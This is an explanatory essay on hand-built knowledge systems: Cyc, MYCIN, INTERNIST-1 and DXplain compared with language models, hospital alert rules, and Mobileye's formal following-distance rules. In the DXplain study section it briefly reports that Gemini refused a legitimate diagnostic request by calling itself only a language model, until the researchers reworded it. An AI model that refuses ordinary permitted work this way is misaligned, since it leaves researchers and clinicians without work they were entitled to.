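Experts also disagree. Cyc once employed a small group of botanists, who regularly puzzled over how to express what they knew. According to a former colleague whom Liu quotes, they took questions they could not settle to Lenat, who chose a representation. Having one person decide keeps a knowledge base coherent, but that person can settle only so many disputes. Cycorp, the company that Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the work, tried larger teams, but Lenat and Marcus report that total output usually fell, partly because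 the work became less coherent. A hospital therefore can't count on getting its knowledge base sooner by hiring more people.

Contexts let a knowledge base store both sides of a disagreement, but someone in the hospital still has to choose between the two specialists' rules about penicillin allergy. Unless the engineer records who made that choice and why, it looks just like an established medical fact in the finished system.

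Cyc originally recorded doubt as a number, giving each assertion a degree of certainty such as 0.99982. Lenat explains that nobody knew the real probabilities. Builders of such systems would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another, which becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's developers therefore dropped the numbers, except where statistics existed, and wrote statements such as "A is less likely than B". These comparisons avoid claiming precision that nobody had, but they are less useful for decisions about risk. A doctor deciding whether to give penicillin needs to know whether the probability of an allergy is one in ten or one in a thousand, which a ranking does not show.

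### Expressive logic is slow

Once people have entered the knowledge, the engine has to use it in reasonable time. Definite clauses, the simple rules of the two-rule prescribing system, are fast to process, but they cannot express much of what people say. If a nurse writes, "The patient believes she is allergic to penicillin, but her doctor doubts it," the system must not treat this as "The patient is allergic to penicillin." To represent the nurse's sentence faithfully, the language must allow statements about other statements.

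Languages that allow this are harder to reason in. First-order logic, which has variables and terms such as "every" and "some", has methods that can prove every conclusion that follows, but they may run forever when a conclusion does not follow. Cyc uses a higher-order logic, which can also make general statements about properties and relations. No program can derive everything that follows in full higher-order logic. A designer therefore has to give up some expressiveness, some speed or the guarantee of finding every conclusion. Most designers restrict the language, but Lenat kept Cyc's language expressive and gave up the guarantee.

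To make Cyc fast enough, its developers stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote a specialised reasoner for each. The system had 20 such reasoners by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. When Cyc receives a question, the fastest reasoner that can make progress on it does so, and this repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

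A reasoner for locations shows how this works, and what it costs. Suppose a bottle is on a shelf, the shelf is in a refrigerator, the refrigerator is in a ward, the ward is in a hospital, and the hospital is in a city. There are five links between these six things. To find out whether the bottle is in the city, a general engine has to follow all five. Cyc's reasoner works out every such pair in advance and looks up the answer in one step. For a chain of n things, it has to store

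n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, which is 15 in this case. If someone moves the refrigerator to another ward, the engineer changes one link, but the program also has to correct the stored pairs that depended on it. Otherwise it will quickly give the wrong location. Faster answers therefore mean more to keep up to date.

Cyc's staff built many of its reasoners to speed it up. When Cyc gave correct answers too slowly in a new application, the staff showed its steps to human experts and asked how they avoided them. The staff often turned the experts' shortcut into a new reasoner. Making a system fast enough can therefore require acquiring more knowledge from experts.

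Cyc's developers kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million consecutive queries that used it had timed out, over decades. Around 2013 the team switched it off, giving up its theoretical guarantee, and the only practical effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

In a high-stakes application, this makes the absence of an argument hard to interpret. If Cyc finds no argument that a drug is dangerous, there may be none, or its reasoners may have missed one or stopped searching. Cyc's step-by-step traces cover only the arguments it finds.

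### How errors spread, and what it takes to find them

Dietterich warns that each addition to a model may introduce an error, which inference then spreads. If an engineer in the invented hospital wrongly files a new antibiotic as a kind of penicillin, the system will refuse it to patients with a penicillin allergy, although they could safely take it. If another patient gets a rash from the new drug, the system will wrongly infer that she is allergic to penicillin and refuse her that as well, even though its rules and the report of the rash are correct. When the engineer corrects the classification, the false allergy will stay in her file unless the system recorded how it was inferred.

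Errors also compound over long arguments like Cyc's. Cycorp has not published an error rate, but if each assertion were 99 percent reliable, 50 independent assertions would all be correct only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Raising this to 95 percent would require each assertion to be about 99.9 percent reliable. At 99 percent reliability, a collection of 30 million assertions would contain 300,000 errors. Rereading the whole collection at two minutes per assertion would take a million hours, or 500 person-years, and reviewers would still miss errors that look right in isolation.

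Cyc's practice of collecting several arguments for and against a conclusion helps limit the effect of errors. With two separate 50-step arguments for the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is free of errors is about 84 percent. If the arguments have ten assertions in common, the chance falls to about 80 percent. Errors in general assertions matter most, because those assertions are the most likely to appear in both arguments. These errors are also the most likely to be found, because they affect so many answers. An error in a rule about a rare drug interaction may go unnoticed until the rule is needed for a patient.

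People can also catch errors by checking the conclusions. Liu cites a press report that Cyc, while working out how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, proposed a school of 1,000 dolphins trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives. A program might reach this conclusion because people can train dolphins, dolphins can carry things, and there is water behind a dam. The proposal did no harm because an analyst could dismiss it, but that protection is missing when a program acts on its own conclusions.

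Cycorp's project with the Cleveland Clinic on genetic disease used a better kind of check. Statistics from patient databases suggested links between mutations and diseases, but many of these links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each one. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and an intermediate step predicted that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels. Researchers could check such predictions against the database, which can reveal mistakes that nobody would find by rereading the rules.

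Correct assertions can also become outdated. XCON needed new rules whenever Digital Equipment Corporation changed its products. If half of its 2,500 rules needed revision each year, revising them would take about 1,700 hours at Cyc's 80 minutes per rule, which is less than a year's work for one engineer. At PUFF's 15 hours per rule, it would take more than nine full-time engineers. XCON's savings would have covered the cost in either case. A hospital department with a few hundred rules may have no permanent engineer, and the loss of developers was one reason systems in Gill's survey fell into disuse.

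The software that applies the rules also ages. In an online discussion quoted by Liu, a former Cycorp employee described spending entire days looking through versions of the same system written 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked. Liu treats such accounts as unverified, but they are what one would expect of a program that has grown for decades.

### Was Cyc worth it?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Its knowledge never enabled it to learn on its own, and Cycorp has published no results on public benchmarks. Its known commercial uses, such as combining databases and finding information, are ordinary, and other companies sell similar products. Even sympathetic researchers have found Cyc hard to assess. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained or could do.

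In public, Lenat took a different view. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a new company, Lucid, was trying to sell products that used Cyc. In one test, Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because an organization chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It had inferred that people who sit side by side know each other. This is sensible, but a specialist at the bank could have written that one rule in an afternoon. Cyc's breadth is worth its cost only if an application needs many such inferences that nobody could have listed beforehand.

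The best evidence that some applications reuse much of an existing knowledge base comes from Cyc's patient-search system at the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat said in 2019 that the system had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions it used to answer queries were already in Cyc. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those queries a simpler system could have answered. One former employee suspected that customers could often have obtained most of the same results with much simpler tools. Cycorp could have tested this by running the system on unusual cases with and without its general knowledge and counting the mistakes.

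Cyc's defenders mostly praise it as research. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* quotes Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team who later worked at Google, as saying that techniques rooted in Cyc have touched most people's lives. These include its ways of representing context and reasoning at scale. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher who considers Cyc the most advanced knowledge base in the range of thoughts it can express, even though industry now has collections with billions of facts. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

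These judgements are compatible with Liu's, because a project can produce good ideas and still fail at its main goal. For high-stakes applications, the most serious problem is the lack of published tests. A customer can inspect the argument behind one of Cyc's answers, but has no independent measure of how often such arguments are right. Liu asked Cycorp about its size, leadership and test results, but received no reply. Cycorp survived as a business, and it and Lucid were still advertising their products when Liu wrote in 2025.

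### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks projects of this kind are a mistake in principle. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly outperformed systems with built-in human knowledge. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human strategy. In Go, programs that learned through self-play overtook those built on human expertise, and in speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed rules about words and the vocal tract. He thinks built-in knowledge helps at first but eventually holds back progress.

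Marcus replied in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that Sutton's examples are closed-ended. The objection is strong for board games. The rules of Go never change, and a program can play millions of games against itself at no risk, whereas a hospital cannot treat millions of patients by trial and error. The objection is weaker for speech, since people constantly say things nobody has said before.

Language models have since weakened it further. They learn by a general method from huge amounts of text and computation, and can discuss nearly any subject. In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle who "they" refers to in the sentences about the police and the demonstrators. Current language models routinely handle sentences like these, including new ones. Sutton has turned out to be right about the breadth of everyday knowledge, which Cyc was meant to provide, because learning can draw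 on millions of documents that people had already written for other reasons, whereas Cyc's staff had to formalise each assertion. Learning is still expensive. Liu puts the cost of training a large model at around $100 million, half of what Cyc cost in total.

Marcus's reply is stronger as a warning about reliability. In the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, larger language models were hardly better at declining unanswerable questions. A system can cover most of an open-ended subject and still fail to recognise the cases it does not cover. Sutton's argument concerns which methods perform best as computation grows, not how a hospital can identify a system's wrong answers before a patient is harmed.

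The lesson is also a much stronger argument against a project like Cyc than against a small set of safety rules. A pharmacist who writes 200 warnings about dangerous drug combinations isn't trying to reproduce human intelligence. Even at 15 hours each, the warnings would take one person about a year and a half, and a learned system could supply the general knowledge around them. This doesn't settle whether language models can also write such rules reliably.

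### A shared successor

Participants in a 2025 workshop proposed building a large new shared knowledge resource for AI. This would let many organizations split a cost that few could afford alone, and let outsiders test the result, which they never could with Cyc.

A shared knowledge base needs people who will settle disagreements and correct errors for as long as anyone depends on it, and Cyc's own attempt at sharing suggests that this is the difficult part. In 2001 Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free subset of its knowledge base. Lenat expected the public to contribute millions of assertions, but they never came. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that the separate versions had diverged and confused users. If hospitals in different countries share a knowledge base and one of them changes a rule about penicillin, someone has to decide whether the others should receive the change and who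 is responsible if the rule is wrong.

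## How have hand-built systems performed in medicine?

Unlike Cyc, hand-built medical programs have a long record of testing. Since the 1970s, researchers have run them on real patients' cases, compared the results with doctors' decisions, and published the scores.

### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Few of its conclusions were certain, so a rule could include a number for the strength of its evidence. For example, one rule in *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) applies when the laboratory has not firmly identified a bacterium, but it is rod-shaped, grows in air and does not hold the dye in a standard stain. The rule assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

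This number is a certainty factor. The scale runs from −1 for "definitely false" to +1 for "definitely true". *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) describes the numbers as expert physicians' estimates of how far a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

Two rules with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The weaker rule removes 40 percent of the doubt that the stronger one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

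The formula has the same form as the noisy-OR model and needs a similar assumption, that the two pieces of evidence are separate. If one rule uses the patient's report of a fever and another uses the temperature on the chart, the program counts one symptom twice and assigns too much confidence to its conclusion.

A certainty factor near zero is ambiguous in EMYCIN, the reusable version of MYCIN's engine. University of Texas' *Certainty Factor Meaning* explains that EMYCIN subtracts a measure of disbelief from a measure of belief, so 0 can mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence on both sides is equally strong. A doctor should order a test if there is no evidence, but look for a mistake if the evidence conflicts.

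Heckerman recalls in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that many AI researchers of the time doubted that ordinary probability was suitable for this purpose, and certainty factors became the standard method in rule-based systems. However, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition contradicts the formula for combining them. It proposes treating a certainty factor as a rescaled likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. On one such scale, the ratio is 1/(1 − CF). Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 then correspond to ratios of 3.33 and 1.67, which multiply to 5.56, giving a combined factor of 0.82.

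On this reading, evidence with a certainty factor of 0.82, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5.56, raises a probability of 50 percent to 85 percent but a probability of one in 1,000 to only about 0.6 percent. A doctor who read the factor as an 82 percent probability would be far too sure that a patient had a rare disease.

### The blinded evaluation of 1979

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections had encouraging results, but the judges knew the source of the advice and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) therefore used a stricter test on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

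A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The doctors and the student could consult any textbook and had no time limit. With the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

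Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. The raters saw these in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that a program had produced one of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
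| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, partly because the student scored low. They do not report that MYCIN was significantly better than any one specialist. The results suggest that it prescribed about as well as the specialists did.

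The evaluators disagreed with each other, so MYCIN's rating of 65 percent does not mean that the program was wrong a third of the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators chose penicillin, but the other four evaluators wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable germ were for a patient with tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues point out that once a program's rules include a rare disease, the program always checks for it, including subtle clues such as a week of headaches before admission. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients covered every treatable germ, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one.

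Every patient in the test had infectious meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered, so the test could not show what the program would recommend in an open world, where a stiff neck can have other causes. Shortliffe had already called it "a dubious assumption" that MYCIN's list of patient characteristics, which had 65 entries in 1975, included everything clinically relevant.

### Why doctors never used MYCIN routinely

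*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that MYCIN's builders could have tested the program on hospital wards with little extra effort, but did not because they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and saw no need for advice.

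MYCIN could explain its reasoning, and its builders expected this to persuade doctors to accept it. In their 1980 survey, doctors rated explanation as the most important requirement for such a program. But doctors may never read the explanation if they have to type for half an hour to get the advice.

Backward chaining also caused a problem in MYCIN because it meant the program controlled the questions. A doctor who knew something crucial had to wait for the program to ask about it, and the program never asked if no rule needed that fact.

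The project also lost its two infectious-disease experts, and funding for further rules was hard to find. By late 1978 nobody was developing MYCIN any more. Within five years its advice was badly out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

The team applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. Stanford's oncology clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data, in any order, on a screen that replaced a paper form. The team had chosen this field partly because the trials' written protocols already contained most of the knowledge the system needed. The protocols also made the setting much less open than a general ward, although specialists still had to add rules for unusual situations.

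### INTERNIST-1

At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to build a diagnostic program for all of internal medicine. By 1982 their program, INTERNIST-1, had profiles of more than 500 diseases and used about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program scored a diagnosis by converting ratings to points. Each profile rated how strongly a finding suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had the finding. A separate rating measured how important it was to explain the finding.

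Here is an invented patient, scored with the published profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease.

| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| Jaundice, which weakly suggests the disease | +4 |
| History of chronic alcoholism, which suggests it more strongly | +10 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen, likewise | +10 |
| No fever, although most patients with the disease have one | −15 |
| A minor finding that the disease does not explain | −6 |
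| **Total** | **+3** |

The program ranks all candidate diseases by score and sets aside those that fall too far below the top-ranked disease. It then looks for that disease's competitors. Two diseases are competitors if together they explain no more findings than one of them does alone, and the program treats the patient as having only one of them. Otherwise the patient may have both.

Miller and colleagues say that the program assumes such a group of competitors to be a "closed (i.e., exhaustive) set of diagnoses", which is a closed-world assumption about diseases. A patient whose disease has no profile still gets a ranked list, and a poor match can come first because the ranking depends on scores relative to the leader. The penalty for unexplained findings provides a clue that something is missing, if the user looks at the findings as well as the ranking.

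In a 1982 evaluation, Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program performed about as well as the doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in the journal. The researchers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

One weakness was its handling of time. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (Miller, 2010) gives the example of two patients. The first has pain around the navel that moves to the lower right abdomen within hours, followed by fever, which suggests appendicitis. The second has had pain in the lower right abdomen and fever for a long time and later gets pain around the navel, which suggests Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation. The program's vocabulary could record the pain as acute or chronic, but its descriptions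 of the two patients were otherwise identical.

Pople designed a successor to INTERNIST-1 that could represent time, place and severity. Myers had already spent ten years on the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base, and he objected that the new design would need another "person-century" of work. He and Miller instead put the existing knowledge into a program for personal computers, called Quick Medical Reference or QMR, which answered narrower questions quickly. A full INTERNIST-1 consultation had taken 60 to 90 minutes.

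Contributors wrote each profile after reading 50 to 250 articles, which usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. By 2010 the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years of work. It went out of date much more slowly than MYCIN's, because the signs of an untreated disease change slowly. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 percent of a typical profile changes each year, whereas the best treatments change within a few years. A system that recommends drugs will therefore probably need much more upkeep than one that suggests diagnoses.

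Even so, QMR did not last as a product. A company sold it in the 1990s, but sales faltered. Miller suspects doctors got too little training to keep using it.

### Four programs on 105 cases

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested the commercial programs QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases. The researchers entered the cases into each program using that program's vocabulary, then compared its ranked list of diagnoses with the experts' diagnoses.

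The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and none of the programs suggested half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable. But each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and accepted as relevant.

Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suit doctors who can pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. The programs therefore cannot substitute for a doctor, and they are least useful to someone with little medical knowledge. Kassirer (1994) gave the field a C in an editorial in the same journal issue, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

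### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in 1984, is still in use and now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the language models GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. Three academic centres had compiled the cases from real patients more than 20 years earlier. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the answers were probably not in the models' training data.

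The researchers gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini returned a message that it was only a language model and could not respond, so the researchers reworded the request.

DXplain cannot read a case summary, so people had to convert each case into its vocabulary. Three doctors from outside the DXplain team read each case and marked all the findings and, separately, those they thought relevant to the diagnosis. The researchers kept the findings that at least two doctors had marked. Feldman and Hoffer, who did not know the diagnoses, then matched these findings to DXplain's vocabulary. The vocabulary describes laboratory results only in categories such as high and normal, and they counted any value within 5 percent of the normal range as normal.

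The table shows how often the correct diagnosis appeared when DXplain had all the findings.

| Correct diagnosis | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, with laboratory data | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top 25, without it | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the top 5, with laboratory data | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| In the top 5, without it | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

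None of these differences is statistically significant. With laboratory data, DXplain led GPT-4 by three patients. If we treat the two results as independent, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from DXplain being 13 percentage points worse to 30 points better. The hospital group's press release nevertheless has the headline *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*.

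DXplain's lead over GPT-4 also disappears when it receives only the findings that doctors considered relevant, which is how people currently use it. With those findings and laboratory data, it listed 23 correct diagnoses, the same number as GPT-4. Choosing relevant findings is also unreliable. In a sample of the cases, about half of the findings marked as relevant were marked by only one of the three doctors.

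The laboratory that built DXplain ran the study, and Hoffer co-wrote a 1987 paper on the program. The unpublished cases and blinded matching reduce the risk of bias but do not remove it. The language models date from early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Feldman and colleagues expected the results to change.

The result for GPT-4 may also depend on how people prompt it. Feldman and colleagues cite a test by Rutledge on the same 36 cases, in which GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis among its top six 61 percent of the time. They think this agrees well with their own 64 percent, but that figure is for the top 25. In their test, GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis among its top five only 36 percent of the time. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain the gap between 36 and 61 percent, which is much bigger than the difference between GPT-4 and DXplain.

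The hand-built system did have a clear advantage in that the researchers could often find out why it had made a mistake. DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version of the test. In one case, the disease profile lacked an abnormal blood protein that the patient had. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the profile counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. Engineers can correct both faults in minutes. Other misses were harder to fix. When a patient had only vague findings such as fever and anaemia, DXplain ranked common diseases above the rare one the patient had, which is usually the right order.

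At least one language model found six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed. Because the systems missed different cases, the researchers suggest using the two kinds of system together.

### A test of 21 language models

A larger study from the same hospital group, published in 2026, tested newer language models but no hand-built system. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, first age, sex and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. Medical students graded the answers.

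When given all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time. But at the early stage, when a doctor must list the possible diagnoses and decide what to test for, each failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80 percent of the time. Combined scores for the whole process ranged from 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78 percent for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

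The 90 percent figure should not be compared with DXplain's 72 percent, because the 29 cases were published and may have been in the models' training data, while DXplain's 36 cases were chosen for their difficulty. The 80 percent failure rate is not comparable either, because Feldman and colleagues checked only whether the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list. As the 1994 results show, a list can include the correct diagnosis even when most of it is useless. To find out whether a hand-built system still has an advantage, researchers would have to give it and current language models the same unpublished cases in stages.

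The early stage of diagnosis matters most for safety in an open world. A doctor who leaves a disease off the initial list of possible diagnoses may never order the test that would reveal it. Language models do very well on complete patient records, but without that test the record will be incomplete.

### Patients whose disease is not in the knowledge base

All 36 correct diagnoses in the DXplain study were in the program's knowledge base. The study therefore measured how well DXplain ranks diseases it has profiles for, but not how it handles other diseases. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, made this distinction when they reused the 105 cases from the 1994 study, by including a score for whether the correct diagnosis was in a program's knowledge base.

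Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that doctors first recognised in 1976, shows how a new disease gets into such a system. Myers's team added a finding to a profile only if two separate groups had reliably reported it. For a new disease, the team had to piece together reports of single patients. After larger studies appeared in 1979 and 1980, Myers rewrote the profile from scratch. The rule kept rumours and errors out of the knowledge base, but it also prevented the program from helping with the first patients, when doctors knew least about the disease.

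Researchers could test this weakness by deleting the profiles of ten of the 36 diseases from DXplain, rerunning the cases involving them, and checking whether its explanations show that the top diagnosis leaves important findings unexplained. If they do, a careful doctor might suspect an unknown disease. Nobody can cleanly delete a disease from a language model, so a comparable test would need a disease discovered after the model's training ended.

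### Rules that go silent and warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals also use written rules that run in the background and interrupt a doctor only when an order looks dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. These rules read the patient's electronic record, so doctors don't have to type in the data as they did with MYCIN, but the rules stop working if the record changes in a way their authors did not expect.

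Suppose the invented hospital has a rule that warns the doctor if an order contains drug code 4410, which stands for penicillin, and the patient is allergic to penicillin. The pharmacy then reorganises its catalogue and gives penicillin the code 7193. The rule is still medically correct and the allergy records are accurate, but the rule's condition is never true again. The engine reports no error, because a false condition is not an error, so the doctors see no warning and assume there is no danger. MYCIN's engine also ignored a rule if its conditions were false or if it could not establish them.

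The hospital could count how often each rule fires. A working rule that normally fires five times a week has only a 0.7 percent chance of staying silent for a week, so a silent week is a good reason to check it. But a rule that normally fires twice a year has a 14 percent chance of staying silent for a year, so a broken rule about a rare reaction could go unnoticed for years.

Regular testing is a better safeguard. Myers's team stored a set of textbook cases and reran them all every two or three years to check that changes to the knowledge base had not spoiled old results. The hospital would have to run its test after every change to its codes and enter the test order through the same menu that doctors use, because a stored order with the old code would still trigger the warning.

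A rule can also fire correctly and achieve nothing because the doctor dismisses the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors at the hospital place 100 dangerous orders a year and the rules catch 95. If so many other warnings are trivial that doctors heed only one in five, the rules prevent 19 dangerous orders. If the hospital deletes its least useful rules, it may catch only 70, but if doctors then heed three warnings in five, the remaining rules prevent 42. Adding a correct rule can therefore make patients less safe if its warnings lead doctors to ignore others.

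This is a problem for the usual way of repairing a hand-built system, which is to add a rule after each accident. After the refrigerator failure, the hospital might require doctors to confirm on every penicillin order that the bottle has stayed cold. The answer will nearly always be yes, so before long most doctors will click "yes" without checking.

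## What happens when written rules depend on sensors?

In a hospital, people enter most of the facts that the rules use, whereas a driverless car has to get them from sensors. Its rules refer to pedestrians, lanes and stop signs, but its cameras produce grids of brightness values, and its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, produces clouds of points. Another program has to turn this data into statements such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" before any rule can apply.

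### From pixels to "pedestrian"

This is a practical form of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. The problem is how to connect a program's symbols to the things they stand for without a person to interpret them. Harnad compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. The two-rule prescriber has the same problem because only the staff connect "allergic" to a patient with a rash.

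*Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) summarizes some assumptions of early AI that the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith faults. Two of them are that perception is a lower-level matter than thought and that the world consists of well-defined objects with properties and unambiguous relations. If both were true, engineers could write the driving rules first and attach a camera later. But a lane under snow has no visible edges, and a person pushing a bicycle fits two categories at once.

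In practice, engineers usually make the connection with a learned classifier. In its simplest form, the link is

pedestrian(o) ← score(o) > τ

where score(o) is the classifier's confidence that object o is a pedestrian and τ is a threshold that an engineer chooses. Cummings points out that a car can invoke its rules for an object only once it has classified the object correctly. A vision system may fail to recognise a motorcycle that is lying on its side after an accident, or a traffic sign behind a branch. If a classifier recognises 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians, a car with a perfect rule about braking for pedestrians will still ignore one in a thousand. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the car would also brake for more shadows and signposts, which is dangerous when another car is close behind.

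A written rule that relies on a learned component to interpret sensor data inherits that component's weaknesses, including confident mistakes about unfamiliar things. Engineers can reduce this dependence by writing rules that need less interpretation. For example, "Keep a safe distance from whatever is ahead" requires an object's position and speed, which are easier to measure than its category.

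### A following distance with a proof

The best-known rules of this kind come from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted written rules because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. A car with the same rate would still have a 37 percent chance of completing a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length proves little. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

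RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a crowded motorway can do nothing if neighbouring cars swerve into it.

One of its rules is not to hit someone from behind. To apply it, the rear car has to keep a distance that is safe in the worst case the designers allow for. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes more gently than the car in front. The minimum distance is

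d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The values below are only for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Maximum acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_r | Minimum braking of the rear car afterwards | 4 m/s² |
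| b_f | Maximum braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car travels 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8 ≈ 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 63 metres.

The proof relies on the front car braking harder. If the two cars ever have the same speed during this manoeuvre, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that it is not negative at the end.

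The other step extends this from one manoeuvre to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake as described and, if it has stopped, stay stopped until the gap is safe. A collision can only follow an unsafe gap, and this response prevents each unsafe gap from leading to a collision.

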